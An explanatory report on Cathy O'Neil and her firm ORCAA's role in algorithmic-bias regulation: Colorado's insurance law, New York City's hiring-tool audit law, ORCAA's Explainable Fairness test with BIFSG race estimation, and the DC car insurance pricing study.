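# Cathy O'Neil's work on insurance and hiring algorithm regulation

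## Who is Cathy O'Neil, and what part did she play in these laws?

Cathy O'Neil is an American mathematician who writes about the harm algorithms can do and runs a company that audits algorithms for such harm. In her best-known book, *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016), she criticized the scoring systems that employers, insurers, lenders and courts apply to large numbers of people. Her company, O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), has since advised insurance regulators in Colorado and Washington, DC, on testing insurers' algorithms for racial discrimination. It also sells the audits that New York City requires of employers who screen job applicants with software.

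### The book and the firm

O'Neil earned a doctorate in mathematics at Harvard and joined the hedge fund D.E. Shaw as a quantitative analyst in 2007. According to *The Darker Side of Data*, an Actuarial Review article for insurance mathematicians about her book *Weapons of Math Destruction*, the financial crisis convinced her that people like her had helped cause it. She left the fund in 2009, worked as a data scientist for an e-commerce start-up, blogged as MathBabe, and quit her job in 2012 to write. The "weapons" in her book are algorithms that operate out of public view, spread to many decisions and do damage.

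In the book, O'Neil cites car insurance research from 2015, for which Consumer Reports collected more than two billion price quotes from across the United States. In Florida, adults with clean driving records and poor credit paid on average $1,552 a year more than people with excellent credit and a drunk-driving conviction. O'Neil could not imagine better evidence of risk on the road than a drunk-driving record, yet insurers gave it less weight than credit. She attributed this mainly to profit, arguing that the people who overpay are more likely to be poor and less likely to know that they are overpaying.

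A review in The American Prospect objected that she had turned from the algorithm, her supposed subject, to the companies' motives. The objection has some merit, because price quotes show what drivers pay but not what their claims cost, and without that information nobody can tell how much of the $1,552 is a charge for risk.

O'Neil also worried that better data would undermine the pooling of risk that insurance relies on. She told Actuarial Review that the pool depends on insurers being "ignorant in certain ways" about who will need the money. The more precisely they can predict each customer's losses, the more each customer pays for their own bad luck. She said she didn't know how to handle predictions of people's future health fairly, and she invited actuaries to make suggestions.

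Regulators later took up the narrower question of whether an insurance price reflects race. An insurer that never asks customers their race can still base prices on their credit scores. Because average scores differ between racial groups in the United States, the score brings information about race into the price, which makes it a proxy for race.

O'Neil objected to employers judging job applicants by credit scores, which were never meant to measure diligence. Someone bankrupted by medical bills then struggles to find work, and their score falls further. She also told the story of Kyle Behm, which 99% Invisible's *The Age of the Algorithm* retells. Behm took time off from college for mental health treatment, then applied for a part-time job at a large supermarket chain. The application included a personality test, and he did not get an interview.

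Two legal terms fit the Behm case. A protected class is a group, defined by a trait such as race, sex or disability, that the law shields from discrimination. Disparate impact is a worse outcome for a protected class under a rule that does not mention that class. A personality test with no question about illness has a disparate impact if it rejects people with a history of mental illness at a higher rate than other people.

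O'Neil was setting up ORCAA as the book came out, and she described a plan in two phases. The firm would first advise organizations on their risks from using algorithms, then build an open-source tool for measuring fairness, which she ultimately wanted to see "used by regulators, not myself". The second phase has departed from that plan at least on openness, since ORCAA's website describes its testing platform, Pilot, as proprietary and patent-pending.

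The firm's main product is the algorithmic audit, an examination of an algorithm in a particular use to find whom it fails and how badly. ORCAA holds that no universal checklist or fully automated review can replace this. In its hiring example, fewer women than men get interviews. The auditor asks whether a legitimate factor, such as years of experience, explains the difference, then adjusts for that factor and measures the gap again. ORCAA calls this procedure Explainable Fairness and treats a large gap that remains as a problem.

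### Colorado: a ban on unfair outcomes

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's insurance law on July 6, 2021. It had passed the state Senate 21 to 14 and the House 41 to 23, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official bill page, *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data* (2021).

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 21-169* (2021), usually written SB21-169, bans unfair discrimination in any insurance practice, from marketing and pricing to claims handling. The protected traits are sex, sexual orientation, gender identity and expression, race, color, religion, disability, and national or ethnic origin. A second ban concerns external consumer data and is carried out through rules that the state's insurance commissioner must write. Insurers use such data to supplement traditional underwriting, the process of deciding whom to cover and on what terms. The statute's examples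 include credit scores, social media habits, education, occupation and court records.

Most of the difficulty sits in the definition of unfair discrimination, which has four elements:

1. An insurer uses external consumer data, or an algorithm or predictive model that draws on such data.
2. The data or the model has a correlation with a protected trait.
3. The use results in a "disproportionately negative outcome" for people with that trait.
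4. That outcome "exceeds the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice", which includes losses and underwriting costs.

Intent is not among them. An insurer can discriminate unfairly under this definition without meaning to and without knowing anybody's race.

O'Neil's Florida example could not show whether the fourth element was present. If a hypothetical insurer priced partly by credit score, and Black drivers paid 15 percent more than white drivers on average as a result, the first three elements would be present. If the Black drivers' claims also cost about 15 percent more, the insurer would have a good answer on the fourth. If their claims cost 5 percent more, claim costs would not support most of the gap. But the statute gives no figure for what is "reasonable". It also compares an outcome with a correlation, which are different kinds of quantity, so somebody has to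 turn its wording into a calculation.

The legislature left writing the rules to the commissioner, who had to consult insurers, consumer representatives and others first. No rule could take effect before January 1, 2023. The rules must require each insurer to disclose what external data it uses and how, maintain a system for detecting unfair discrimination, report what it finds, and have an officer attest that the system is in place. The rules must also give insurers a reasonable period to fix a model that discriminates unfairly.

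The statute has important limits. It does not require an outside auditor, so insurers can do their own testing. The information they submit is confidential, although the commissioner may use it in enforcement and may publish aggregated data. The statute exempts title insurance and most commercial policies. It also does not require insurers to ask customers for their race, so an insurer without those records can test for a racial gap only by estimating race from other information.

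### New York: an audit, a web page and a notice

New York City's law deals with software that sorts job applicants. O'Neil told NBC News in 2023 that such software appeals to employers because applying online has become so easy that they "have to cull the list somehow" (quoted in Popular Science's *NYC will require audits of AI hiring tools for bias*, 2023). NYU Langone Health, a hospital group, received 368,536 applications for 12,796 posts in one fiscal year, or about 29 for each, according to its comment on *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2022), the draft rules of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP).

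The City Council passed the measure, Local Law 144, by 38 votes to 4 on November 10, 2021, as Fortune (2021) reported. It took effect on January 1, 2023, and DCWP began enforcing it on July 5, 2023. The law's text, the New York City Council's *Int. No. 1894-A*, applies to automated employment decision tools (AEDTs), which it defines as computational processes, derived from machine learning, statistics, data analytics or artificial intelligence, that produce a score, classification or recommendation. An AEDT must also "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in screening people for jobs or promotions.

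An employer or employment agency may use such a tool in the city only if an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website before using the tool. At least ten business days beforehand, it must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. A first violation costs up to $500 and later ones between $500 and $1,500, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

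At a minimum, the auditor has to test for disparate impact by sex, race and ethnicity. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, pointed out when enforcement began that this leaves out age and disability. A personality test like the one Kyle Behm took could therefore show no disparity in the required audit and still screen out people with mental illness.

An employer also doesn't have to stop using a tool because of a bad result. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), its answers to common questions, explains that Local Law 144 does not require any particular action on the findings. Other laws against discrimination still apply, and employers have to work out for themselves what those laws require. New York's legislators required employers to publish the evidence but added no new ban on discriminatory outcomes, whereas Colorado's banned such outcomes and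 kept the evidence confidential.

### Where ORCAA came in

ORCAA's public role in these laws began on April 12, 2022, nine months after Polis signed SB21-169. That day, the Colorado Division of Insurance's notice *Division of Insurance Partners with ORCAA to Protect Colorado Insurance Consumers* (2022) named the firm as a contractor that would support the law's implementation. In the full press release, which State of Reform carried, O'Neil called the law "a big step in the right direction" and said she hoped more states and industries would follow. She said clear standards for each industry were crucial, both to protect consumers and to let companies know what the state expected of them. The statute's fourth element lacked such standards.

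The Washington, DC, contract followed within two months. The District's insurance department announced a review of car insurance in DISB's *Department of Insurance, Securities and Banking Protects Residents from Auto Insurance Bias* (2022), dated June 7. The review would look for unintentional bias in the criteria insurers use to accept drivers and set their prices, which might include credit scores, education, home ownership, occupation and marital status. After a public hearing, the department and ORCAA would collect data from insurers, and ORCAA would analyze the data and write a report. The department would work out any changes with the insurers. O'Neil said the effects of big data and AI on car insurance customers were "not fully understood", which was more cautious than what she had written in the book.

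In New York, ORCAA's customers are the companies under regulation. On its website, it offers Local Law 144 bias audits to employers and to the vendors who build hiring tools. If a client has no record of candidates' race or sex, the firm offers to infer them. DCWP ruled out inferred data for bias audits in its answers of June 2023, so such an analysis might teach a client something but could not satisfy the law. ORCAA also has a financial interest here that it lacks as a critic, because an audit mandate (a legal duty to have an algorithm tested or audited) creates demand for what it sells.

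No public evidence shows that O'Neil drafted either law. When the New York bill was before the Council in November 2020, the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU, 2020) cited her book in the first footnote of its testimony, as one of two books on the opacity of automated decisions. The citation is evidence that an advocate for regulation had read her, but not much evidence of who wrote the bill.

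On October 24, 2022, almost a year after the Council's vote, ORCAA's chief strategist, Jacob Appel, submitted the firm's comments on DCWP's draft rules. The department then revised the draft and asked for comments again. None of the 19 comments posted online under DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (2023) is from O'Neil or ORCAA, and neither is on the witness list for the January 23, 2023, hearing (DCWP, 2023).

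Other people did say they had a part in making the law. Stoyanovich wrote to the department that she had taken part in the deliberations before the Council adopted it, and Merve Hickok, the founder of AIethicist.org, told the January hearing that she had been involved since the first draft in February 2020. Such files would not record a private conversation between O'Neil and a legislator, so they cannot rule one out. They do show that O'Neil's firm commented on how to carry out the New York law after it passed, much as the firm joined the work in Colorado after the governor signed the law there.

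## How does her test decide whether an algorithm discriminates?

Colorado's law requires someone to determine when a racial gap in insurance is larger than costs can justify. ORCAA's method for doing this is called Explainable Fairness. The firm applied it to insurance in slides titled *Explainable Fairness* (2022), dated two weeks after Colorado announced its contract. O'Neil, Sargeant and Appel later presented the procedure in a law review article, *Explainable Fairness in Regulatory Algorithmic Auditing* (2024).

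It starts from a simple rule: no group should fare better than others on average unless there is a valid explanation for the difference. The slides turn the rule into five steps:

1. Choose an outcome, such as the price of a policy or the approval of a claim.
2. Infer each person's race or other protected trait.
3. Measure the outcome for each group.
4. If the groups differ, look for other characteristics that could account for the difference, and argue the case for each.
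5. Measure the difference again, accounting for the characteristics that everyone has agreed on.

The last three steps of the law review article's flowchart form a loop, which Nibbelin (2026) describes in *Navigating Risk and Fairness in P&C Insurance with Algorithmic Auditing*, a report on a talk O'Neil gave to actuaries. As long as the regulator finds the gap unacceptable, the company can keep proposing factors to explain it. The system counts as fair if the regulator accepts the remaining gap, and as unfair if the company runs out of explanations first.

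Whether a factor is legitimate depends on what the algorithm is used for. For disability insurance, O'Neil's examples of legitimate factors include the type of injury, the claimant's age and other illnesses, all of which affect how long recovery takes. A credit score might be legitimate when a bank makes a loan, but probably isn't when an insurer decides how long to pay an injured worker.

O'Neil told the Casualty Actuarial Society's 2022 meeting that she never cares how an algorithm was built or what went into it: "I just care how it treats people" (quoted in the society's account of the talk). This approach lets a regulator measure a gap without seeing the insurer's model. But it only works up to the third step, because nobody can argue about whether credit scores explain a gap without looking at them.

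### Estimating race from a name and an address

For the second step, ORCAA uses Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG), which starts from census figures on the race of people with each surname. R-bloggers' *Testing racial predictions with BISG* (2026) gives the example of Mary Johnson, a customer in Essex County, New Jersey. Based on her surname alone, there is a 34 percent probability that she is Black and a 54 percent probability that she is white.

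Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, then brings in her address. The analyst multiplies the probability of each race by a weight for how common that race is in Essex County compared with the whole country, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The probability that Johnson is Black rises to 74 percent. Her first name leads to another revision of the same kind. In symbols, with "∝" meaning "is proportional to":

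P(race | surname, place, first name) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race) × P(first name | race)

The multiplication assumes that surname, first name and place are unrelated among people of the same race. This is only roughly true, since Asian Americans named Nguyen tend to have different first names from those named Patel and to live in different places.

The *Report on Market Conduct Examination* from Washington, DC's insurance department (DISB) describes how the department used BIFSG in its car insurance review. Each driver got seven probabilities, one for each census category. The federal geocoding service matched about 94 percent of the addresses to a census block. If a name or address was unusable, ORCAA skipped the revision based on it and used the remaining information.

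If the method gives each of 1,000 people a 90 percent probability of being Hispanic, and about 900 of them describe themselves as Hispanic, the probabilities are calibrated. The other 100 or so are not errors, because a 90 percent probability already allows for them.

Errors arise when an analyst replaces each person's race probabilities with a single label. In the DC study, ORCAA gave each driver only the most likely label. Applied to surnames alone, that rule would label every Johnson in the country white, although about a third of them are Black. *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches* reports a similar distortion among scientific authors, where assigning labels by a cutoff undercounted Black authors and overcounted white ones.

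Wrong labels also distort the gap. Suppose, with invented figures, that Black drivers pay $1,000 on average and white drivers pay $700. If 20 percent of the drivers labeled Black are actually white, and 10 percent of those labeled white are actually Black, the measured averages are $940 and $730, and the gap appears to be $210 instead of $300.

This calculation assumes that the errors have nothing to do with price, which is doubtful. Address is part of the race estimate, so a price that varies by neighborhood can track estimated race more closely than actual race, and the measured gap can then be too large. (DC bars car insurers from pricing by territory, which should limit the problem there.)

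Lawyers who advise insurers have mostly worried about false accusations of discrimination. Debevoise's *The Final Colorado AI Insurance Regulations* (2023) warned that BIFSG's "significant error rate", combined with a rigid numerical test, could produce findings that "merely reflect noise in the data". Debevoise's *Colorado Approves Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers* (2025) repeated the point about the error rate.

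The objection is partly right. Derby, Dowd and Mortenson, in *Constructing Confidence Intervals for BIFSG Disparity Estimates*, show that ordinary statistical software understates the uncertainty in these gaps because it treats the estimated races as known, so a regulator who relies on the usual significance test will be too confident. But random errors in the labels tend to shrink a real gap, as in the $300 example, so they can protect an insurer that does discriminate. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) note that little is known about how the standard regressions behave when race comes from such estimates, even though regulators have begun to write them into draft rules.

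BIFSG can get many individuals wrong and still be useful for this test, which needs group averages. Without race records, the practical alternative is often no test at all. Lenders have faced similar problems for much longer, and DISB cites the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's use of the surname-and-address version in its reviews of lending. Still, long use is weak evidence of accuracy: Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) say in *The Fair Lending Model* that theirs is the first empirical account of how financial institutions actually test for algorithmic discrimination.

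ORCAA has been open about the weakness, conceding in its slides that no method of inference is perfect. In September 2023 it hosted a conference on the subject with the law firm DLA Piper. One stated aim of *Promises and Limits of Inferring Protected-Class Data for Disparate Impact Testing*, by Appel, Borden and colleagues, is to identify open questions. Using the full probabilities instead of labels would be a partial improvement. Mary Johnson would then count as 74 percent of a Black customer, which would keep the head count right, but her premium would still go into the averages of groups she doesn't belong to.

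### The car insurance example

For car insurance, the slides take the loss ratio as the outcome. This is the share of premiums that the insurer pays out in claims. The reason for the choice is a short piece of algebra. A premium has to cover losses, expenses and profit, so:

Premium = Losses + Expenses + Profit

Loss ratio = Losses / Premium = (Premium − Expenses − Profit) / Premium

Loss ratio = 1 − Expense ratio − Profit ratio

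Suppose a driver pays $1,000, of which $600 goes to claims, $250 to expenses and $150 to profit. The loss ratio is 0.60, or 1 − 0.25 − 0.15. If another driver costs twice as much in claims and pays twice as much, with expenses and profit also doubled, the loss ratio is still 0.60. A higher price that only reflects higher risk therefore doesn't create a gap in loss ratios, but a difference in the share of the price going to expenses or profit can. ORCAA holds that an insurer might be able to justify a difference in expenses between racial groups, but probably not a difference in profit.

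The regulator would ask for one row of data per policy, with the customer's name and address, the premium and the losses. The policies should be comparable, and most or all of their claims settled. ORCAA then infers race and reduces it to a variable that is 1 for white, Asian and Pacific Islander customers and 0 for everyone else. The first test is a linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to the data:

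Loss ratio = c + β₁ × Race + ε

In this equation, c is the average loss ratio of the group coded 0, β₁ is the difference between the two groups' averages, and ε is the unexplained remainder for each policy. If the averages were 0.55 for the group coded 0 and 0.65 for the group coded 1, β₁ would be 0.10. The insurer would keep ten cents more of each premium dollar from the group coded 0 for expenses and profit.

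If β₁ is very small or not statistically significant, the test ends there and the insurer passes. The significance condition favors small insurers, because with only a few hundred policies, a large gap can easily fail to reach significance.

Averaging loss ratios policy by policy can also misstate how much of its premiums an insurer pays out. Suppose one driver pays $500 and claims $500, and another pays $1,500 and claims nothing. Their loss ratios are 1 and 0, which average 0.5, but the insurer has paid out only a quarter of the $2,000 it collected. A regression with one row per policy averages the ratios in this way, so a dollar of claims counts for more on a cheap policy than on an expensive one. A regulator interested in the share of total premiums paid out would want to weight the policies by premium.

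### When an explanation hides the problem

If a gap appears, the insurer can propose factors to account for it. O'Neil likes to illustrate this with graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973, where the university admitted men at a higher rate than women overall. Within departments the rates were nearly equal, and the overall gap arose because women had tended to apply to the more competitive departments. In her view, both findings are true.

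But accounting for a factor can also hide discrimination. Suppose an insurer earns extra profit from people with low credit scores, and Black customers have lower scores on average. Adding credit scores to the regression explains much of the gap and shrinks β₁, even though Black customers still pay the extra profit. The results would look much the same if credit scores reflected a real difference in expenses.

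ORCAA's safeguard is the balancing test, which a factor generally has to pass before it can count as legitimate. It uses r-squared, the share of the variation in one quantity that a regression on another accounts for, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). For a credit score, the calculation is:

Ratio = (r-squared of credit score predicting loss ratio) / (r-squared of race predicting credit score)

A high ratio means that the factor says a lot about the outcome relative to what it gives away about race. Here is the calculation for two factors, with invented numbers:

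| Proposed factor | r-squared, factor predicting loss ratio | r-squared, race predicting factor | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit score | 0.009 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| Speeding tickets | 0.006 | 0.003 | 2 |

The 0.09 would result if the two racial groups were the same size, their average scores were 60 points apart, and the standard deviation of all scores was 100 points. Credit score predicts the loss ratio better than speeding tickets do, but it has a far stronger link to race, so the ratio of its predictive power to that link is much lower.

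Whether either factor passes depends on three thresholds. The ratio must be at least x, and the r-squared in the denominator can be at most y. All the accepted factors together must not predict race beyond z, which prevents several weak proxies from combining into a strong one. The slides don't give values for x, y and z. If x is 1, tickets pass and credit scores fail. If x is 0.05, both meet the ratio threshold, but a y of 0.05 would still exclude credit scores.

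Suppose the regulator accepts two factors, the value of the car and the FICO credit score. The final regression is then:

Loss ratio = c + β₁ × Race + β₂ × Value + β₃ × FICO + ε

If β₁ is now very small or not significant, the insurer passes. Otherwise it has an unexplained disparity.

### Does the balancing test work?

A ratio of two small numbers can vary widely, and here the numerator will usually be small. In the DC data, 85 percent of drivers had no claims, and the claims that did occur varied enormously in size. A real relationship can also have very little effect on r-squared. DISB found that a driver's past claims clearly predicted a higher premium in the next period, yet adding them to the regression raised r-squared only from 0.797 to 0.799.

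In the invented example, a few large crashes could move the numerator for credit scores from 0.009 to 0.018. The ratio would double to 0.2, and with x at 0.15 the factor would go from failing to passing even though the insurer uses it the same way. Random errors in the race labels also raise the ratio, because they weaken the measured link between race and credit score. A regulator could pool several years of claims and ask for a margin of error around the ratio. Jacob Appel of ORCAA wrote in a May 2022 comment on the slides that the firm could consider measures other than r-squared.

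The formula in the slides also differs from O'Neil's description of the test. In the Digital Insurance interview *'Cannibalizing their own industry'*, she says the test compares how well a piece of data predicts risk with how much it stands in for race. The numerator in the slides instead measures how well the data predicts the loss ratio. If an insurer prices credit scores exactly in line with the claims they predict, people with low and high scores will have the same loss ratio. The score could then predict claims very well and still get a numerator of zero.

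Within the slides' procedure this does little harm, because the loss ratio already accounts for risk and a factor that doesn't predict the ratio couldn't explain the gap anyway. But a regulator shouldn't read a failing ratio as proof that credit scores are unrelated to risk. The balancing test that DISB later described avoids this problem by comparing a factor's link to race with its value for estimating how often drivers claim and how much the claims cost, but DISB did not run the test in its study.

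Some factors may be exempt from the test. Appel expected insurers to insist on using the value of the car, because some of their costs are fixed. A $100 commission is 20 percent of a $500 premium but 5 percent of a $2,000 one, so cheap policies have higher expense ratios. Appel thought ORCAA would have to allow such factors "even if they are highly correlated with race". He suggested requiring a clear causal link to expenses, but admitted that the firm still needed to figure this out.

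DISB went further and accepted factors with a "rational explanation", meaning a plausible account of how they contribute to losses, even without strict proof of causation. Driving record qualifies, although DISB says it is unclear whether Black and Hispanic drivers' additional infractions come from different driving or different enforcement. If the police stop Black drivers more often for the same driving, accounting for driving record would hide part of an unfair gap, and no balancing test would prevent this.

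### Who makes the choices?

The choice of outcome can determine the test's result before anyone debates which factors to consider. In the DC data, Black drivers paid more on average than white drivers, but insurers also paid out more in claims per premium dollar for Black drivers (60 cents) than for white drivers (36 cents). Black drivers do worse when the outcome is the premium, but if it is the loss ratio, the share of premiums paid out in claims, the test in the slides would find no sign that insurers keep a larger share of their money.

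The loss ratio isn't neutral either, because it counts only the claims that people file, and DISB points out that wealthier drivers can more easily pay for some damage themselves. DISB concentrated on premiums because price matters a great deal to consumers and the data were fairly complete. Those reasons are sensible, but an insurer could give equally sensible ones for preferring the loss ratio.

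O'Neil leaves such choices to the insurance commissioner. She told Digital Insurance that deciding what is allowable is "way above my paygrade". Her role is to measure how much information a factor gives about risk and how much it gives about race. According to Nibbelin, she said at her 2026 talk that judges and regulators often prefer factors that people can control or that relate directly to risk. The hard negotiations are about geography and credit scores, which insurers have long used and may reflect the effects of past discrimination.

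The law review article's flowchart also leaves the decisions open. *Algorithm Audits* (2025), slides for a California Assembly committee, includes a version with two footnotes. One says that deciding whether a gap is "big" is a separate process that could have its own flowchart. The other says that the parties negotiate whether a factor is "valid", for instance with a balancing test.

This is a reasonable division of labor, but the auditor also makes choices that aren't purely technical. If the auditor codes white and Asian customers as one group, for example, the regression cannot detect an insurer that treats Asian customers worse than white ones. The commissioner needs to approve such choices too, preferably before anyone has seen the results. In its slides, ORCAA suggests applying the same balancing test to a whole industry, which would at least stop each insurer from negotiating the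 version that suits it best.

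## What happened when insurance regulators took up this approach?

Colorado drafted a statistical test for life insurers in 2023, but by June 2026 it had not adopted one for any kind of insurance. In Washington, DC, ORCAA first analyzed the racial gap in car insurance prices, and the District's regulator has since been trying to write a test for the factors behind that gap.

### Colorado's rules

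Regulation 10-1-1, the first rule under SB21-169, took effect for life insurers on November 14, 2023, according to the law firm Locke Lord's summary, *Colorado Insurance Division Adopts Proposed Algorithm and Predictive Model Governance Regulation* (2023). The rule implements the statute's governance requirements, including controls for detecting unfair discrimination and a yearly report to the state.

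Colorado extended the rule to car and health insurers in October 2025, with their first reports due on July 1, 2026, according to Willkie's *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation* (2025). The statute protects other traits, but insurers' controls under this rule only have to check for discrimination by race. Insurers have to fix any such discrimination they find through quantitative testing. The state left the details of that testing to a separate rule.

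### The draft test

In September 2023, the Colorado Division of Insurance released a draft of the separate rule, *Concerning Quantitative Testing of External Consumer Data and Information Sources*, which applied only to life insurance. Insurers would use BIFSG to sort applicants into four groups: Hispanic, Black, Asian and Pacific Islander, and white. They would then run two regressions.

One is a logistic regression, which models the chance of a yes-or-no result, in this case whether the insurer approves an application. The other is a linear regression on price, measured as the premium per $1,000 of coverage:

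Premium per $1,000 = c + β₁ × Hispanic + β₂ × Black + β₃ × API + controls + ε

Each β is the difference between that group and white customers. The draft permits controls only for policy type, coverage amount, age, gender and tobacco use, so an insurer could not add income or credit score to explain away a gap.

The testing stops if a difference has a p-value of .05 or more, meaning that chance could fairly easily produce a gap that large. It also stops if the difference is small, which for approvals means less than five percentage points. An insurer that approved 90 percent of white applicants and 84 percent of comparable Black applicants would therefore have to keep testing. For prices, the limit is 5 percent above the average for all policies.

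The price limit is slightly looser than it appears because the average for all policies includes the group being tested. Suppose white customers pay $2.00 per $1,000 of coverage and Black customers, who hold a fifth of the policies, pay $2.12. Black customers pay 6 percent more than white customers but only 4.7 percent more than the overall average of $2.024, so the insurer passes.

An insurer over either limit would have to look for the variables responsible. It would fit a model with every variable it uses, then fit it again with race added. If the coefficient on any external variable changed, the insurer would have to treat that variable as unfairly discriminatory and fix the problem.

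This last step has a serious flaw. The comparison makes sense for a model of deaths or claims, where a credit score might seem to predict risk only because it stands in for race, but the draft applies it to the insurer's own decisions. An insurer calculates prices from a formula, and a regression with all the right variables in the right form would reproduce those prices exactly. Adding race would then change no coefficients, however strongly a variable stood in for race. In practice the regression won't match the formula perfectly, so most coefficients will change slightly, and the draft doesn't say how large a change must be to count. The result could depend more on how well the regression copies the formula than on whether the formula is fair.

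By July 2024 the American Council of Life Insurers, the life insurers' trade association, had written a rival draft with the same title, and the American Academy of Actuaries (2024) sent the state comments on it. Colorado adopted neither version. In *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025), the Colorado Division of Insurance excused life insurers from describing their testing in their 2024 and 2025 reports but said it expected a description in later ones.

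The state then dropped that expectation. On June 10, 2026, three weeks before the first car and health reports were due, it reissued the bulletin and extended the waiver to car and health insurers. For each type of insurance, the waiver now lasts until the state adopts a testing rule, according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*. Insurers still need controls for detecting discrimination, and the law's ban still applies. But almost five years after the governor signed the law, Colorado had no official way to calculate whether an insurer had broken it.

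### How much of the draft came from ORCAA?

ORCAA's name appears nowhere in the draft. The firm had a contract to support the law's implementation, and DISB lists that work among ORCAA's earlier projects, so it probably gave some advice on testing. The public record doesn't show what the advice was. The draft can at least be set beside the car insurance example in ORCAA's 2022 slides:

| | ORCAA's slides | Colorado's draft |
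|---|---|---|
| Estimate of race | BIFSG | BIFSG |
| Outcome | Loss ratio | Approval, and premium per $1,000 of coverage |
| Explanations allowed | Negotiated, usually after a balancing test | Five fixed controls |
| Gap that passes | Very small or not significant | Not significant, or below the 5-point or 5 percent limit |
| If the gap remains | The insurer can propose another factor | The insurer tests its variables and remedies any that fail |

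Colorado's draft is close to ORCAA's general procedure, but that isn't good evidence that O'Neil or her firm wrote it. Both estimate race and then run a regression with controls, which are ordinary tools that lending regulators used before ORCAA existed. Colorado didn't use the loss ratio or the balancing test, the more distinctive parts of ORCAA's method. It also put Asian customers in a separate group, which avoids a weakness of the slides.

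### What ORCAA measured in Washington, DC

ORCAA's role is much clearer in DC, where it did the analysis. DISB had already examined some car insurers' pricing models and found that they worked as intended, with no factor that would directly introduce bias. That review did not establish whether many factors, each with some link to race, added up to a racial gap in what people pay.

DISB required every car insurer in the District to submit data. ORCAA estimated customers' race and focused on policies from 2019 to 2021 that covered one car and one driver, which make up 64 percent of the District's car policies. Neither DISB nor ORCAA audited the insurers' data. When asked about their practices, none of the insurers described checking whether a rating factor was correlated with race before using it.

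DISB's *DC Department of Insurance, Securities and Banking Reveals Findings of Study* (2024) announced the results on November 19. On average, white drivers paid $705 a year, Asian and Pacific Islander drivers $722, Hispanic drivers $849 and Black drivers $1,031. Black drivers paid $326, or 46 percent, more than white drivers.

ORCAA then added possible explanations for the gap to a regression. Controlling for four of them, including the driver's age and driving record and the car's age, reduced the gap to $295. Adding further factors, such as marital status, coverage limits and past lapses in insurance, reduced it to $271. Together, these factors accounted for about a sixth of the original gap. DISB did not set a threshold for how large a remaining gap was acceptable, so the study did not give a pass or fail result.

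The $271 is the gap that remained after ORCAA accounted for the factors it could include. It is not a measure of discrimination, because several important factors were missing. DISB had not collected credit scores, homeownership discounts or the value of the cars. Its claims records covered only the same three years as the premiums, and it could not follow drivers who changed insurers. DISB's summary lists claim history among the factors behind the $271, but the regression that produced the figure did not include claims.

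Credit alone could matter a great deal. The Consumer Federation of America's *Comments on Report on Market Conduct Examination* (2024) listed average prices for DC drivers with clean records of $557 with excellent credit and $1,306 with poor credit. The federation asked DISB to study credit next, along with education, occupation, homeownership and other socioeconomic factors. If credit did explain much of the $271, DISB would still have to decide whether it was an acceptable explanation.

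The American Academy of Actuaries commented on the draft study in June 2024. It pointed out that ORCAA had not accounted for deductibles, annual mileage or whether a customer bought full coverage or only liability. It also objected to the way ORCAA grouped driving records into three categories. A driver with one at-fault accident falls into the same category as a driver with three, although insurers usually add a surcharge for each accident. This grouping can understate how much of the gap driving records explain.

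DISB tried to estimate the effect of claims separately. It found that each claim raised the next premium by about $30, with little difference between Black and white drivers, and concluded that claims could not explain very much of the $271. That is reasonable for a recent claim at renewal, but the estimate is weaker evidence about a driver's full history, because earlier claims may already be part of the previous premium, which the regression holds constant.

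The same analysis produced what DISB called a "Black penalty" of $35. Among drivers with the same previous premium and number of recent claims, Black drivers' next premium was $35 higher than white drivers'. Most of this difference could come from the old gap in premiums rather than a new surcharge. In the regression, each extra dollar of previous premium predicts only about 91 cents more in the next one. If the average gap between Black and white drivers stays at $326, the previous premium therefore leaves about $30 of it unexplained, which would probably show up as an effect of race.

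### Do losses explain the prices?

Insurers mainly replied that Black drivers pay more because they cost more to insure. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association, in a statement quoted by Carrier Management, said that any group that paid higher premiums also had more accidents, more claims and higher losses. The National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (NAMIC, 2024) called the method flawed and said that, despite the flaws, the study did not support the idea of unfair discrimination.

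DISB could compare premiums with losses for 237,595 policies from 2019 and 2020. The last column here is simple subtraction, using the unrounded figures:

| Estimated race | Average premium | Average losses | Loss ratio | Premium minus losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | $710 | $256 | 0.36 | $453 |
| API | $735 | $280 | 0.38 | $455 |
| Hispanic | $859 | $370 | 0.43 | $489 |
| Black | $1,024 | $612 | 0.60 | $413 |

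Black drivers paid 1.44 times as much as white drivers, but their losses were 2.38 times as high. Their loss ratio, the outcome in ORCAA's slides, was therefore higher, meaning that they paid less relative to their losses than white drivers did. If a regulator required equal loss ratios and left white drivers' premiums unchanged, Black drivers' average premium would have to rise to about $1,690.

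A third measure, the dollars insurers kept per policy, gives a different result. Insurers kept the most from Hispanic drivers, $35 more than from white drivers, even though they paid out a larger share of Hispanic drivers' premiums. DISB gives no margin of error for these averages, and a few very large claims can change them. The academy also warned against broad conclusions about which group is more profitable unless the premiums and losses are well aligned.

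DISB included the loss ratio in its 2022 list of outcomes to study but later emphasized premiums, partly because its claims data had more gaps. Some insurers had sent claims in a form that DISB could not link to premiums, and claim totals for the newest policies could still change. DISB also sees its job as more than checking that prices match costs, and says it has an interest in making premiums racially equitable. The academy answered that a higher average premium for one group is not in itself a harm in law or actuarial practice, and asked DISB to define harm.

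The insurers have the stronger argument about group averages. The figures give no sign that Black drivers as a group pay more than their losses would justify, which would be a strong defense under a law like Colorado's that compares the outcome with losses. But group averages can't show that insurers charge the right people. More than 80 percent of drivers in every racial group had no claims. If an insurer raises prices for poor credit, a careful Black driver with poor credit may pay for other people's crashes while the average price for Black drivers still looks low relative to their losses.

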